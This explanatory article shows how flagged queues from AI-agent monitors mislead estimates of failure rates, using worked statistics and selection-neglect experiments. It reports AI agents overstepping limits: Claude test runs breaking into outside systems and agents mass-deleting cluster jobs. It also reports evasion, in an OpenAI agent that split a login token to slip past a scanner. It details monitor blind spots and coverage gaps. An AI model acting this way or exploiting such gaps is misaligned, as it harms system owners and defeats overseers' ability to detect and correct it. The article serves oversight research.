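# How flagged failures distort estimates of how often AI systems fail

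## From all AI outputs to the flagged few: the stages and the rates

Organisations that run AI systems at scale cannot read most of what those systems produce. They rely on monitors, which are automated systems, often language models, that score outputs and flag some for attention. An overseer, meaning a person who reviews AI outputs or decides policy from the results of such review, therefore works mainly from the flagged stream, the cases that a monitor, a user or a colleague singled out. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for test runs in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which were read by Claude rather than by a person.

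Problems arise when someone uses the flagged stream to estimate how often the system fails. A failure is an output or action that a fully informed reviewer would judge unacceptable under a stated definition. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all outputs, flagged or not, that are failures. A monitor flags cases because they look bad, so failures should be far more common among flagged cases than among all outputs, and the flagged cases don't directly give the base rate. The failure rate people see depends on which stage they observe between the original output and the public report.

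### The path of a case

Most published accounts of monitoring concern AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), outlines the process. After an agent has acted, a monitor reads a transcript of what it did and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. Anthropic gave much more detail in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff were using widely at the time.

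Some outputs are never monitored. For most internal users, Anthropic ran one monitor on all the extended-reasoning output from its most common agent set-ups, but it sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a digest of the company's next risk report on the security blog ai.rud.is, gives the same sampling rates. It also describes an incident in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out from the deletion.

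Even where a monitor runs, it may see only part of the case. Anthropic's offline monitors read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier blocks dangerous commands so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, unlike the offline monitors, this classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The user sees even less, because the agent normally receives the denial and tries another way, and the software calls in a human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

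The monitor flags an output when the score or verdict it gives passes some threshold. In the April report, Anthropic's two main monitors each flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they covered. At this stage, a flag means only that the output needs a closer look. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for the company's customers, states that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against instructions, and that monitoring can both miss problems and flag legitimate work.

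Flagged outputs often pass through another filter before reaching a reviewer. One of Anthropic's second-stage filters discarded 95% of what the first stage had flagged and condensed the rest, so about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. Across the whole pipeline, researchers read about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's run) a week. Such filters also remove real failures. Mythos Preview twice mass-deleted cluster jobs by mistake, and the monitor flagged both exchanges, but the pipeline did not pass them on. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focused on high-risk behaviour, which did not include careless deletion.

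A reviewer who finds something strange reports it on the company's internal Slack, where staff decide how much effort to spend investigating it. They are less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear way of leading to a major incident. Some investigations end in a public report. Cases also arrive by routes that bypass the monitor: users press the thumbs-down button, send emails or post on social media, and engineers come across bad code while working on something else. Each route is biased in its own way towards what people notice and bother to report.

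People outside the company see much less. An OpenAI customer who receives an alert can retrieve at most a description of its category, not the transcript. Legislators see mainly the incidents that a company discloses. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar complained that, by the company's own account, the earliest break-in happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic has also disclosed an earlier break-in, from January, which its first search had missed.

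### The rates and how they fit together

Two rates describe the monitor. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true failures that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Two more rates describe the resulting queue of flagged cases. The flag rate is the share of all outputs that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true failures.

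The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that get flagged. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are false, but the two can differ greatly when failures are rare.

Write *p* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. An output can enter the queue by being a failure that the monitor catches, which has probability *p* × *s*, or by being an acceptable output that it flags wrongly, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. Adding them gives

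flag rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, then gives the chance that a flagged case is a failure:

P(failure | flag) = P(flag | failure) × P(failure) / P(flag)

The left-hand side is precision. On the right, P(flag | failure) is *s*, P(failure) is *p*, and P(flag) is the flag rate, so

precision = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

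The same relation is simpler in odds. The odds that a flagged case is a failure equal the odds for any random case, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by *s* / *f*, which is how many times more likely a failure is to be flagged than an acceptable output is. The monitor determines only this ratio. The base rate determines the rest, so a monitor's precision in one deployment need not be the same in another.

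### A million sessions

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 agent sessions, each running from a user's request to the end of the task. The base rate is 0.1%, the monitor's sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. Suppose also that no filter follows the monitor, and that human reviewers read every flagged session and judge each one correctly. The assumption about reviewers is generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. But assuming perfect review isolates the effect of selection, which is large even without human error.

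| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable sessions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%. The monitor is 90 times more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable session, but acceptable sessions outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so flagging 1% of them produces far more flags than catching 90% of failures. Catching every failure would raise precision only to 9.1%. For half the flagged sessions to be failures, the false-positive rate would have to fall elevenfold, from 1% to about 0.09%.

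The true base rate is 0.1%. Someone with partial access to these numbers could come away with any of several others.

| Figure | Calculation | Value | Compared with the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 900 / 10,890 | 8.3% | about 83 times too high |
| Flag rate | 10,890 / 1,000,000 | 1.09% | about 11 times too high |
| Confirmed failures over all sessions | 900 / 1,000,000 | 0.09% | slightly too low |
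| Failure rate among unflagged sessions | 100 / 989,110 | about 0.01% | about 10 times too low |

Reviewers see the first of these rates in their daily work. A dashboard typically shows the flag rate, which would misstate the failure rate even if every flag were correct, because it would still leave out the missed failures. Dividing confirmed failures by all sessions comes closest to the true failure rate. The result equals *p* × *s*, so here it omits only the 10% of failures that the monitor missed.

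That estimate is close to the true rate largely because reviewers get through the whole queue. If they had time for only 500 of the 10,890 cases, picked at random, they would expect to confirm about 41 failures. Dividing 41 by a million sessions would give a failure rate of 0.004%, about 1/24 of the true rate.

Adding a second filter shortens the review queue but changes the rates again. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 8.5% after the first stage and 0.4% after both. The share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, on a test set of only 52 real dangerous actions. As an illustration, if those rates applied to a million commands, of which 1,000 were dangerous, the first stage would flag 934 dangerous commands and 84,915 harmless ones,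 a precision of 1.1%. After the second stage, 830 dangerous and 3,996 harmless commands would remain, raising precision to 17.2%. Someone reviewing the final list would spend much less time on harmless commands but would miss another 104 dangerous ones that the first stage had flagged.

A sensitivity figure means little unless one knows which stage it describes. GovAI makes this complaint about Anthropic, which publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts constructed to contain harmful behaviour) but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a human. Gaps in coverage also reduce the share of failures caught. If failures are spread evenly, a monitor with 90% sensitivity that covers a quarter of the traffic catches about 22.5% of them. They may not be spread evenly, because the unmonitored part of an organisation could easily be the one where people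 give agents the most freedom.

### Two opposite errors from one queue

Two overseers who don't consider how the monitor chose the 10,890 flagged sessions could count them correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. One might see the 900 failures, roughly one session in twelve, and conclude that failures are common. The other might see the 9,990 false alarms, 91.7% of the flagged sessions, and conclude that the alarms are nearly always wrong and the system is therefore safe.

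The first overseer treated a selected sample as if it had been drawn at random, an error called selection neglect. Applying the 8.3% rate to a million sessions would give about 83,000 failures, when there are 1,000. It is easy to make the same mistake with published figures. To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic presented these as rates among flagged sessions. A reader who took 6.3% as the rate at which Claude Code does serious damage would be overestimating it, possibly by a very wide margin. Comparing the two modes also assumes that the pipeline was about equally good at picking out harmful sessions, and equally prone to false alarms, in both.

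The second overseer is partly right. For a given monitor, lower precision does go with a lower base rate. If 1% of sessions were failures, the same monitor would have a precision of 47.6%. But an overseer who sees only the queue doesn't know the monitor's error rates. If the base rate were 1% and the monitor's false-positive rate were 10%, the monitor would flag 9,000 failures and 99,000 acceptable sessions. Precision would again be 8.3%, even though the system would be failing ten times as often.

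The argument has a second gap, because a system that rarely fails isn't necessarily safe. A thousand failures in a million sessions might be tolerable if they were clumsy summaries but not if they were deleted databases, and precision doesn't measure how severe failures are. Ignoring the alarms would also be a mistake, because a flagged session in the example is about 800 times more likely to be a failure than an unflagged one.

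The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review that looked for misuse by people rather than failure by an AI, but the inference is similar. A Claude model searched the contractors' side of the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff set aside traffic from Anthropic's own teams and from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harmful output), read the remaining 62 transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is good evidence about those 62, but it supports a conclusion about the other conversations only to the extent that the model would have flagged any misuse in them. As further support, Anthropic pointed out that the conversations were mostly short.

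### What counts as one case, and what counts as a failure

All the rates above are per session. Suppose each session contains 20 commands and each failed session contains exactly one bad command. The base rate per command is then 0.005%. Suppose also that 10,000 people ran 100 sessions each, with failures scattered at random among them. About 9.5% of them would have had at least one failure. A developer could truthfully publish 0.005%, 0.1% or 9.5% for the same period of use.

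False alarms accumulate in the same way. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of commands, independently of one another, will flag at least one command in 18% of acceptable 20-command sessions. This may be why auto mode can have a false-positive rate of 0.4% per command while Gusto, a company that uses it, finds a denial in about 10% of its sessions. If every denial were mistaken, around 26 independent checks per session would produce that 10%. Some of Gusto's denials were presumably correct, so the match is only rough.

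Sometimes a failure is visible only in the whole trajectory, not in any single step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to get at other systems' private solutions when it ran into a scanner that looks for login tokens. The agent split the token into two fragments and reassembled them at runtime, so that the token never appeared in one piece. OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces something nobody would approve. This case could therefore count as one bad trajectory with no bad steps. Counts also depend on how runs are grouped into incidents. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed involved seven runs, because four runs of one test had attacked the same target.

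The definition of failure affects the rates at least as much as the unit does. Anthropic's 6.3% counted only harm graded 7 or above on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, so a lower cut-off could only add cases. The two job deletions that Anthropic's pipeline dropped were failures judged by what the user wanted, but apparently not by the second-stage filter's standard.

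Suppose the organisation in the million-session example widened its definition of failure to include 4,000 minor failures, 500 of which had been flagged but counted as false alarms. The base rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. The monitor would have flagged the same sessions as before, but precision would rise from 8.3% to 12.9%, because 1,400 of the 10,890 flagged sessions would now count as failures. Sensitivity would drop from 90% to 28%.

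## What flag counts alone can say about the true failure rate

The million-session example started from a known base rate and worked out what the queue would contain. An overseer has to reason the other way, from the queue back to the base rate, and the queue doesn't hold enough information for that. To see why, take a flagged stream fed only by the monitor, leaving aside for now the reports that come from users and colleagues. The argument has three premises:

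1. The base rate equals confirmed failures per output divided by sensitivity. With perfect review, confirmed failures per output equal *p* × *s*, as before, so dividing by *s* leaves *p*.
2. Sensitivity depends on the missed cases, since it is a share of all failures, missed ones included.
3. The flagged stream contains no missed cases, because a missed failure is one that the monitor didn't flag.

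So the flagged stream can't reveal the sensitivity, and without the sensitivity nobody can turn a count of confirmed failures into a base rate.

After reviewing the whole queue, the overseer knows that the monitor flagged 900 failures and 9,990 acceptable sessions out of a million. Those two counts are not enough to determine three unknowns: the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The original values of 0.1%, 90% and 1% fit the counts, but so do many others. For example, the counts would be the same if the base rate were 10%, a hundred times as high, and the monitor caught 0.9% of failures and wrongly flagged 1.11% of acceptable sessions.

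The scores of flagged cases may indicate how many failures the monitor missed, but only for failures of a kind it at least partly recognises. If most confirmed failures scored far above the threshold and hardly any scored just above it, then presumably few such failures lie just below it. But a failure of a kind the monitor doesn't recognise at all would score like an ordinary output, so the scores near the threshold would not reveal it.

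### How wide the range is

In the example, the base rate could be anywhere from 0.09%, if the monitor missed no failures, to 99%, if all 989,110 unflagged sessions were failures. The upper limit is below 100% only because reviewers cleared 9,990 sessions.

Users would notice if nearly every session went wrong, which is a good reason to reject a failure rate of 99%. But this reasoning relies on knowledge about unflagged sessions, which the queue doesn't contain. It is also much weaker when the failures are hard for users to see, such as a subtle error in a long piece of code.

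Assumptions about the monitor narrow the range of possible failure rates. If the monitor flags at least a given share of failures, the true failure rate is at most the number of confirmed failures per output divided by that share.

| Assumption about the monitor | Lowest base rate | Highest base rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 99% |
| It flags failures at least as often as acceptable sessions | 0.09% | 8.3% |
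| Sensitivity is at least 10% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Sensitivity is at least 50% | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| Sensitivity is at least 90% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

The 8.3% in the second row is the monitor's precision. If flagged sessions fail at least as often as randomly chosen ones, the overall failure rate is at most 8.3%. That limit might not hold, because a monitor that is good at catching clumsy failures could still do worse than chance overall if most failures were polished outputs that looked more acceptable than the average acceptable one. An overseer who treats precision as the overall failure rate is assuming, probably without realising it, that the monitor does no better than chance.

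Assuming a sensitivity of at least 50% has a much larger effect, lowering the highest possible base rate from 99% to 0.18%. But that limit then depends almost entirely on the reasons for believing sensitivity is that high.

Collecting more flags doesn't help narrow the range of possible failure rates. With 900 confirmed failures, chance variation makes the count uncertain by about 6.5% either way. Monitoring 100 million sessions instead of one million would reduce that uncertainty to about 0.65%, but without an assumption about sensitivity, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from 0.09% to 99%.

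Trends in confirmed failures are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a developer halves the true failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1% of sessions and, in the same month, doubles the monitor's sensitivity from 45% to 90%. Reviewers would confirm 900 failures per million sessions both before and after. If the developer had improved only the monitor, the confirmed count would have doubled, and the system would have appeared to get worse.

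In real pipelines, the true failure rate is even less certain, because people don't review every flagged transcript. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, combines figures from several Anthropic publications to estimate that Anthropic's monitors process some 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. They flag roughly 100,000, of which people review about 50. If all 50 were failures, the failure rate would be at least one in a million or one in two million, depending on how many transcripts the monitors processed. The reviews would set no useful upper limit on the rate, because no person would have judged the other 99,950 flagged transcripts or any of the unflagged ones.

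### Why a monitor looks perfect from inside its own queue

An overseer can't calculate the monitor's sensitivity from the reviewed cases, because reviewers see only the cases it flagged. In the example, the monitor had flagged all 900 failures that reviewers found, so the calculation gives a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 90%. It would give 100% for any monitor that caught at least one failure, however many it missed.

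The statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes analysed this problem in medicine in 1983. Doctors tend to order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients who screen positive, and to send most of those who screen negative home. If researchers then measure the screening test's accuracy using only the patients who had the definitive test, they leave out most of the people whose disease the screening missed. Verification bias is the error in a detector's measured accuracy that results from checking mainly the cases it flagged.

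The bias also makes the monitor's false-positive rate look worse than it is. Reviewers in the example saw only sessions the monitor had flagged, so it appears to catch every failure. But all 9,990 acceptable sessions they saw had been flagged too, so its false-positive rate appears to be 100%.

Checking some unflagged cases can correct the estimate if the failures found there are weighted to account for the cases left unchecked. Suppose reviewers also check 10,000 unflagged sessions picked at random, or about one in 99. They would expect to find about one failure, which would represent about 99 failures among all unflagged sessions. Adding those 99 to the 900 caught failures gives a sensitivity of about 90%. Without the weighting, 900 caught out of 901 found would give 99.9%. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction along these lines, which requires at least some checked unflagged cases, such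 as those from a random audit.

### OpenAI's five months of monitoring

In March 2026 OpenAI published *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, which describes how it monitors the agents that write code for its staff. Misalignment here means that a model acts against what its makers intend. The monitor, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each agent's whole conversation, including its reasoning and commands, and sent the more serious cases to people.

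SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, meaning the sustained covert pursuit of a hidden goal.

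These counts show how often the monitor raised a moderate alert. Pistillo and colleagues put the rate at 0.001% to 0.01% of trajectories, depending on how many tens of millions of trajectories there were. The counts also show that people had a manageable number of moderate alerts to read, about seven a day.

Flag counts alone don't establish how often the agents misbehaved. The 1,000 alerts include tests and presumably some false alarms, so the number of real failures could be much smaller. For illustration, if 300 alerts were real failures and there were 30 million trajectories, the true failure rate would be at least 0.001%. The rate would be 0.002% if the monitor caught half of such failures, and 0.1% if it caught one in a hundred.

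The zero at the top severity level is the more reassuring figure, and people are more likely to misread it. It means that the monitor recognised no such case. How many could have gone unrecognised depends on the monitor's sensitivity. A monitor that catches half of such cases would have at least a 5% chance of missing all of them if there were up to four. For a monitor that catches a tenth, the limit is 28, and for one that catches a hundredth, it is 298. These figures assume that missing one case makes the monitor no more likely to miss the next. If all the cases shared a feature that prevented the monitor from recognising them, the count would be zero however many there were. Even 298 cases would be a very small fraction of tens of millions of trajectories, but a handful of cases of real scheming would matter a great deal.

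The zero also covers only the traffic that the monitor read. OpenAI put that at 99.9% of its internal coding traffic in March. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reported later estimates from METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits that each placed a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. Across all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models, the share was lower, somewhere between 75% and 94%. OpenAI's 99.9% figure covers only coding, which is part of what its agents do. Some eligible traffic also went unread. METR estimated that the monitor skipped about 10% of eligible Codex traffic from May to July. OpenAI's staff had already noticed this gap, and they fixed it during the review.

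### Comparing two detectors

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This evidence avoids the simplest form of verification bias, because employees can report a failure whether or not the monitor has flagged it.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many failures employees reported and which ones. A monitor that catches only 37% of reportable failures would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. The same is true of a monitor that catches 74% when there are ten reports, or 97% when there are a hundred. GovAI objects that the perfect match is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour, since any reasonable monitor would catch that too.

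Capture-recapture estimation makes the logic of this comparison explicit. Ecologists use it to count animals that they can't see all at once. They catch some fish from a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For failures, a monitor and a group of users can stand in for the two catches:

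estimated total failures = (found by monitor × found by users) / found by both

In the million-session example, the monitor caught 900 failures. Suppose users independently reported 50 failures, 45 of which the monitor had also flagged. The estimate is 900 × 50 / 45 = 1,000, which is correct. The users' reports serve as a test set for the monitor, which caught 45 of the 50, or 90%, so its 900 catches should be 90% of the total. Users reported five of the 100 failures that the monitor missed, and the estimate includes the other 95, which neither the monitor nor the users reported.

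That inference is sound only if the two detectors work independently, so that a failure the monitor catches is no more likely than any other to be one that a user reports. Real failures vary in how noticeable they are, and this breaks the assumption. Suppose there are also 4,000 subtle failures, of which the monitor catches 5% and users report 0.25%:

| | All failures | Monitor flags | Users report | Both |
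|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 45 |
| Subtle | 4,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,100 | 60 | 45.5 |

Applying the formula to the totals gives 1,100 × 60 / 45.5, or about 1,450 failures, when there are actually 5,000. The monitor appears to catch 76% of failures but catches only 22%. The detectors agree so often because both mostly find the obvious failures, and more agreement lowers the formula's estimate of how many failures remain to be found. OpenAI's perfect match is the extreme case, because when the monitor has flagged everything that people reported, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed failures.

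The estimate will instead be too high if the monitor mostly catches destructive commands and users mostly report bad answers, because the two lists will then hardly overlap. Adding a third detector lets statisticians model some of the dependence between detectors, but they still have to assume something about the failures that all three miss.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by Claude shows how much a second look can change a count. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's count of such break-ins was evidently zero until then, and its first review raised it to three. That review missed a break-in from January. It was in a set of transcripts that, as Anthropic later explained, staff came across only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

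The later search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again. The staff who designed it already knew about the four, so it wasn't an independent second catch, and the capture-recapture formula's estimate that nothing was missed isn't reliable. Even an independent search that found only 47% of break-ins on average would find all four about one time in twenty. The search is still good evidence against a large number of similar incidents, mainly because it covered so many transcripts.

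### What synthetic test cases measure

Evaluators who plant failures know where all of them are, so they can count the ones a monitor misses. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic both currently assess their offline monitors this way, using synthetic attacks. The share flagged measures the monitor's sensitivity to the planted failures. That figure applies in deployment only if real failures are about as easy for the monitor to detect.

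A monitor's sensitivity can depend as much on the mix of failures as on the monitor itself. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones. On a test set that is 80% blatant, its sensitivity is 80%. If only 30% of real failures are blatant, its sensitivity in use is 42.5%. With 900 confirmed failures in a million sessions, dividing by the test figure gives a base rate of 0.11%, while the true rate is 0.21%. A tester who knew the real mix could reweight the results, but that mix includes failures that nobody has found. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines this problem for a monitor tested before deployment, when no real examples exist. It measures how the monitor's miss rate varies with the method used to generate the harmful transcripts.

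Testing on real failures avoids the problem of artificial cases but reintroduces selection bias, because a failure can enter the test set only if someone noticed it. Such sets also tend to be small. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real dangerous actions. Even if those cases are typical, a miss rate of 17% on them is compatible with a true miss rate between about 9% and 30%.

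Most published tests also cover only the monitor. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review that follow its monitors, and that OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. They propose planting flaws across all agent activity, including parts that no monitor covers, and reporting the share that both the monitors and the people miss. Apollo has planted failures of varying severity in real agent trajectories to test two automated checks, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review. Nobody has published an equivalent test of the human reviewers.

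Other industries do test the people responsible for detection. US clinical laboratories must process samples for which only the regulator knows the correct results, and airport screeners see fake weapons added to their X-ray images, which also helps keep them alert. Pistillo and colleagues caution that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so planted cases plausibly make detection look better than it is. If so, a failure rate calculated from the measured sensitivity will be too low.

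### What companies would need to publish

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring from what Anthropic and OpenAI have made public, and those are the only two companies it knows of that have published anything on the subject. It recommends that companies:

1. report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline sends to human review;
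3. report the fraction of those that the reviewers then escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are meant to represent.

Multiplying the first three fractions gives the end-to-end sensitivity. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its outputs, its pipeline sends 80% of the planted attacks in monitored traffic to a person, and reviewers escalate 75% of those. The end-to-end sensitivity is then 54%. If reviewers had confirmed 900 failures per million outputs, the estimated base rate would be 0.09% / 0.54, or about 0.17%. This estimate again assumes that failures are spread evenly, which is one reason to report coverage separately for each type of deployment.

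The delay in the fourth recommendation affects counts as well as the harm a failure can do before anyone stops it. When detection takes three months, as it did with the earliest break-in that Anthropic first disclosed, any count for the latest quarter is incomplete, and a recent fall in failures may only mean that some cases haven't been found yet. The fifth recommendation is the hardest to carry out because a company can measure the other four quantities directly but has to judge the resemblance for attacks that have never happened.

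METR examined some of this evidence more closely in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic's case for low risk consists of eight claims, some about the models and some about the safeguards around them. METR's best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards, and called the *Risk Report* "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

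Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone would therefore probably overestimate the monitoring's sensitivity and underestimate the rate of undetected failures. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions.

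Working from a company's own report has limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether people review the flags properly. METR piloted the approach at Anthropic in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks testing part of the company's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Each vulnerability shows that the monitors can miss a certain kind of failure. How much it lowers their sensitivity depends on how often that kind of failure occurs in normal use, which a test that deliberately produces the failure can't measure.

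## How people judge a failure rate from cases chosen for them

An overseer who reads flagged cases all week will form some impression of how often the system fails, even though those cases can't reveal the rate. Selection neglect, the error of treating a selected sample as if it were random, can distort that impression. Economists have measured it in controlled experiments, mostly with students and more recently with police officers. Their results give some idea of who makes the error, under what conditions, and what helps prevent it.

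### Three errors that are easy to confuse

In the million-session example, the overseer neglected selection by taking the 8.3% failure rate among flagged sessions as the rate for all sessions. Base-rate neglect is a different error, in which someone ignores a base rate they already know. For example, an overseer might know that only 0.1% of sessions fail and that the monitor catches 90% of failures, yet think a newly flagged session is 90% likely to be a failure, when the right figure is 8.3%. Her mistake concerns a single case, and she had the information to avoid it. An overseer who neglects selection is usually still trying to work out the base rate.

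The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Errors/Biases in Clinical* (2021) gives the example of a clinician whose last five patients with panic disorder all happened to have symptoms of an eating disorder. If a student asked her how often the two occur together, she would probably give too high a figure. Similarly, an overseer who spent last week dealing with a deleted database may overestimate how often agents delete databases, even if she found the case in a random sample.

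Availability and selection errors need different remedies. Keeping a written tally helps against availability errors because the overseer no longer has to rely on memory. But if the tally includes only flagged cases, it does nothing to correct selection errors.

### Estimating an average when some numbers are hidden

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) measured selection neglect in an experiment at the University of Bonn, using a task that removes most other sources of error. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Subjects estimated the average of the six and earned more for greater accuracy.

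Each subject first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed more numbers, mainly ones on the same side of 100 as the guess. A subject who had guessed "above" saw every remaining number over 100, and saw lower numbers only if there were fewer than three high ones. Subjects knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they started.

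The correction is fairly easy. After a guess of "above", any hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so the best estimate for each is 70. In one task, subjects saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. The visible numbers average 130, but counting each hidden number as 70 lowers the average to 110.

A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones, so it had equivalent information, all of it on the screen. Its mean answer was 109.8, almost exactly right. The group with hidden numbers gave a mean answer of 119.4, about halfway between the correct answer and the one that ignores the hidden numbers.

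The group with hidden numbers had 74 subjects and the control group had 38, and each subject did eight tasks. Enke scored every answer on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. The group with hidden numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Expected earnings from the estimates were €6.33 for the group with hidden numbers and €10.32 for the control group.

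Few subjects consistently corrected halfway, even though the average score was about one half. Enke pooled the main group with two variants of it and looked for the method that best fitted each subject's answers. For 60% of subjects, that method was either exact correction or full neglect. Only 53% used one method consistently enough for Enke to call it stable, and 87% of those either corrected exactly or neglected selection fully. The less consistent subjects also neglected selection, but by different amounts in different tasks.

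If overseers divide in the same way, a team's average estimate could be far from every member's own estimate. For example, if five reviewers put the failure rate at 0.1% and five put it at 8.3%, the average would be 4.2%.

### Why the hidden numbers drop out

Subjects might have thought about the hidden numbers but failed to work out how to correct for them, or they might never have thought about them at all. Enke ran further treatments, with 72 to 75 people each, to distinguish between these explanations.

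In one experiment, subjects saw four out of eight numbers, chosen at random. They had no selection to correct for, and the sensible approach was to count each hidden number as 100, the average of all the possible numbers. Many subjects still averaged only the four they could see, which difficulty in understanding selection can't explain.

Another comparison made the arithmetic harder but kept the correction the same. In the simple version, every number was either 70 or 130. In the complex version, the low numbers were still all 70, but the high ones could be 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 or 150. In both versions, someone who had guessed "above" knew that each hidden number was a 70. Neglect was still 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on Enke's scale in the complex version. Cutting the draws from six to two, with the complex version's numbers, lowered neglect by a similar amount. People seem less likely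 to remember the hidden numbers when they are busy with the visible ones.

This result is worrying for AI review, where the reviewer sees a long transcript full of commands and has to decide whether each was acceptable. If the effect carries over, judging flagged cases well would itself make reviewers more likely to forget the unflagged ones.

Enke also added a reminder, in the instructions and on the screen, to pay attention to the numbers that the computer wasn't showing. The mean neglect score fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10, which closed about half the gap between the main group and the controls. That is a large effect for one sentence, but a good deal of neglect remained, so some subjects presumably struggled with the correction even when they remembered it was needed.

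Subjects who first did six practice tasks, and saw the true average after each round, ignored how the cases had been selected as much as subjects who hadn't practiced. People who oversee AI systems are in a worse position to learn from experience, because they rarely find out the true failure rate.

### Knowing that a filter exists

Professional overseers know their queue is filtered, and some of them set the monitor's threshold, so they may judge the failure rate better than experimental subjects do. Enke's subjects also knew about the filter and exactly how it worked, which weakens this objection, but another experiment gives it some support.

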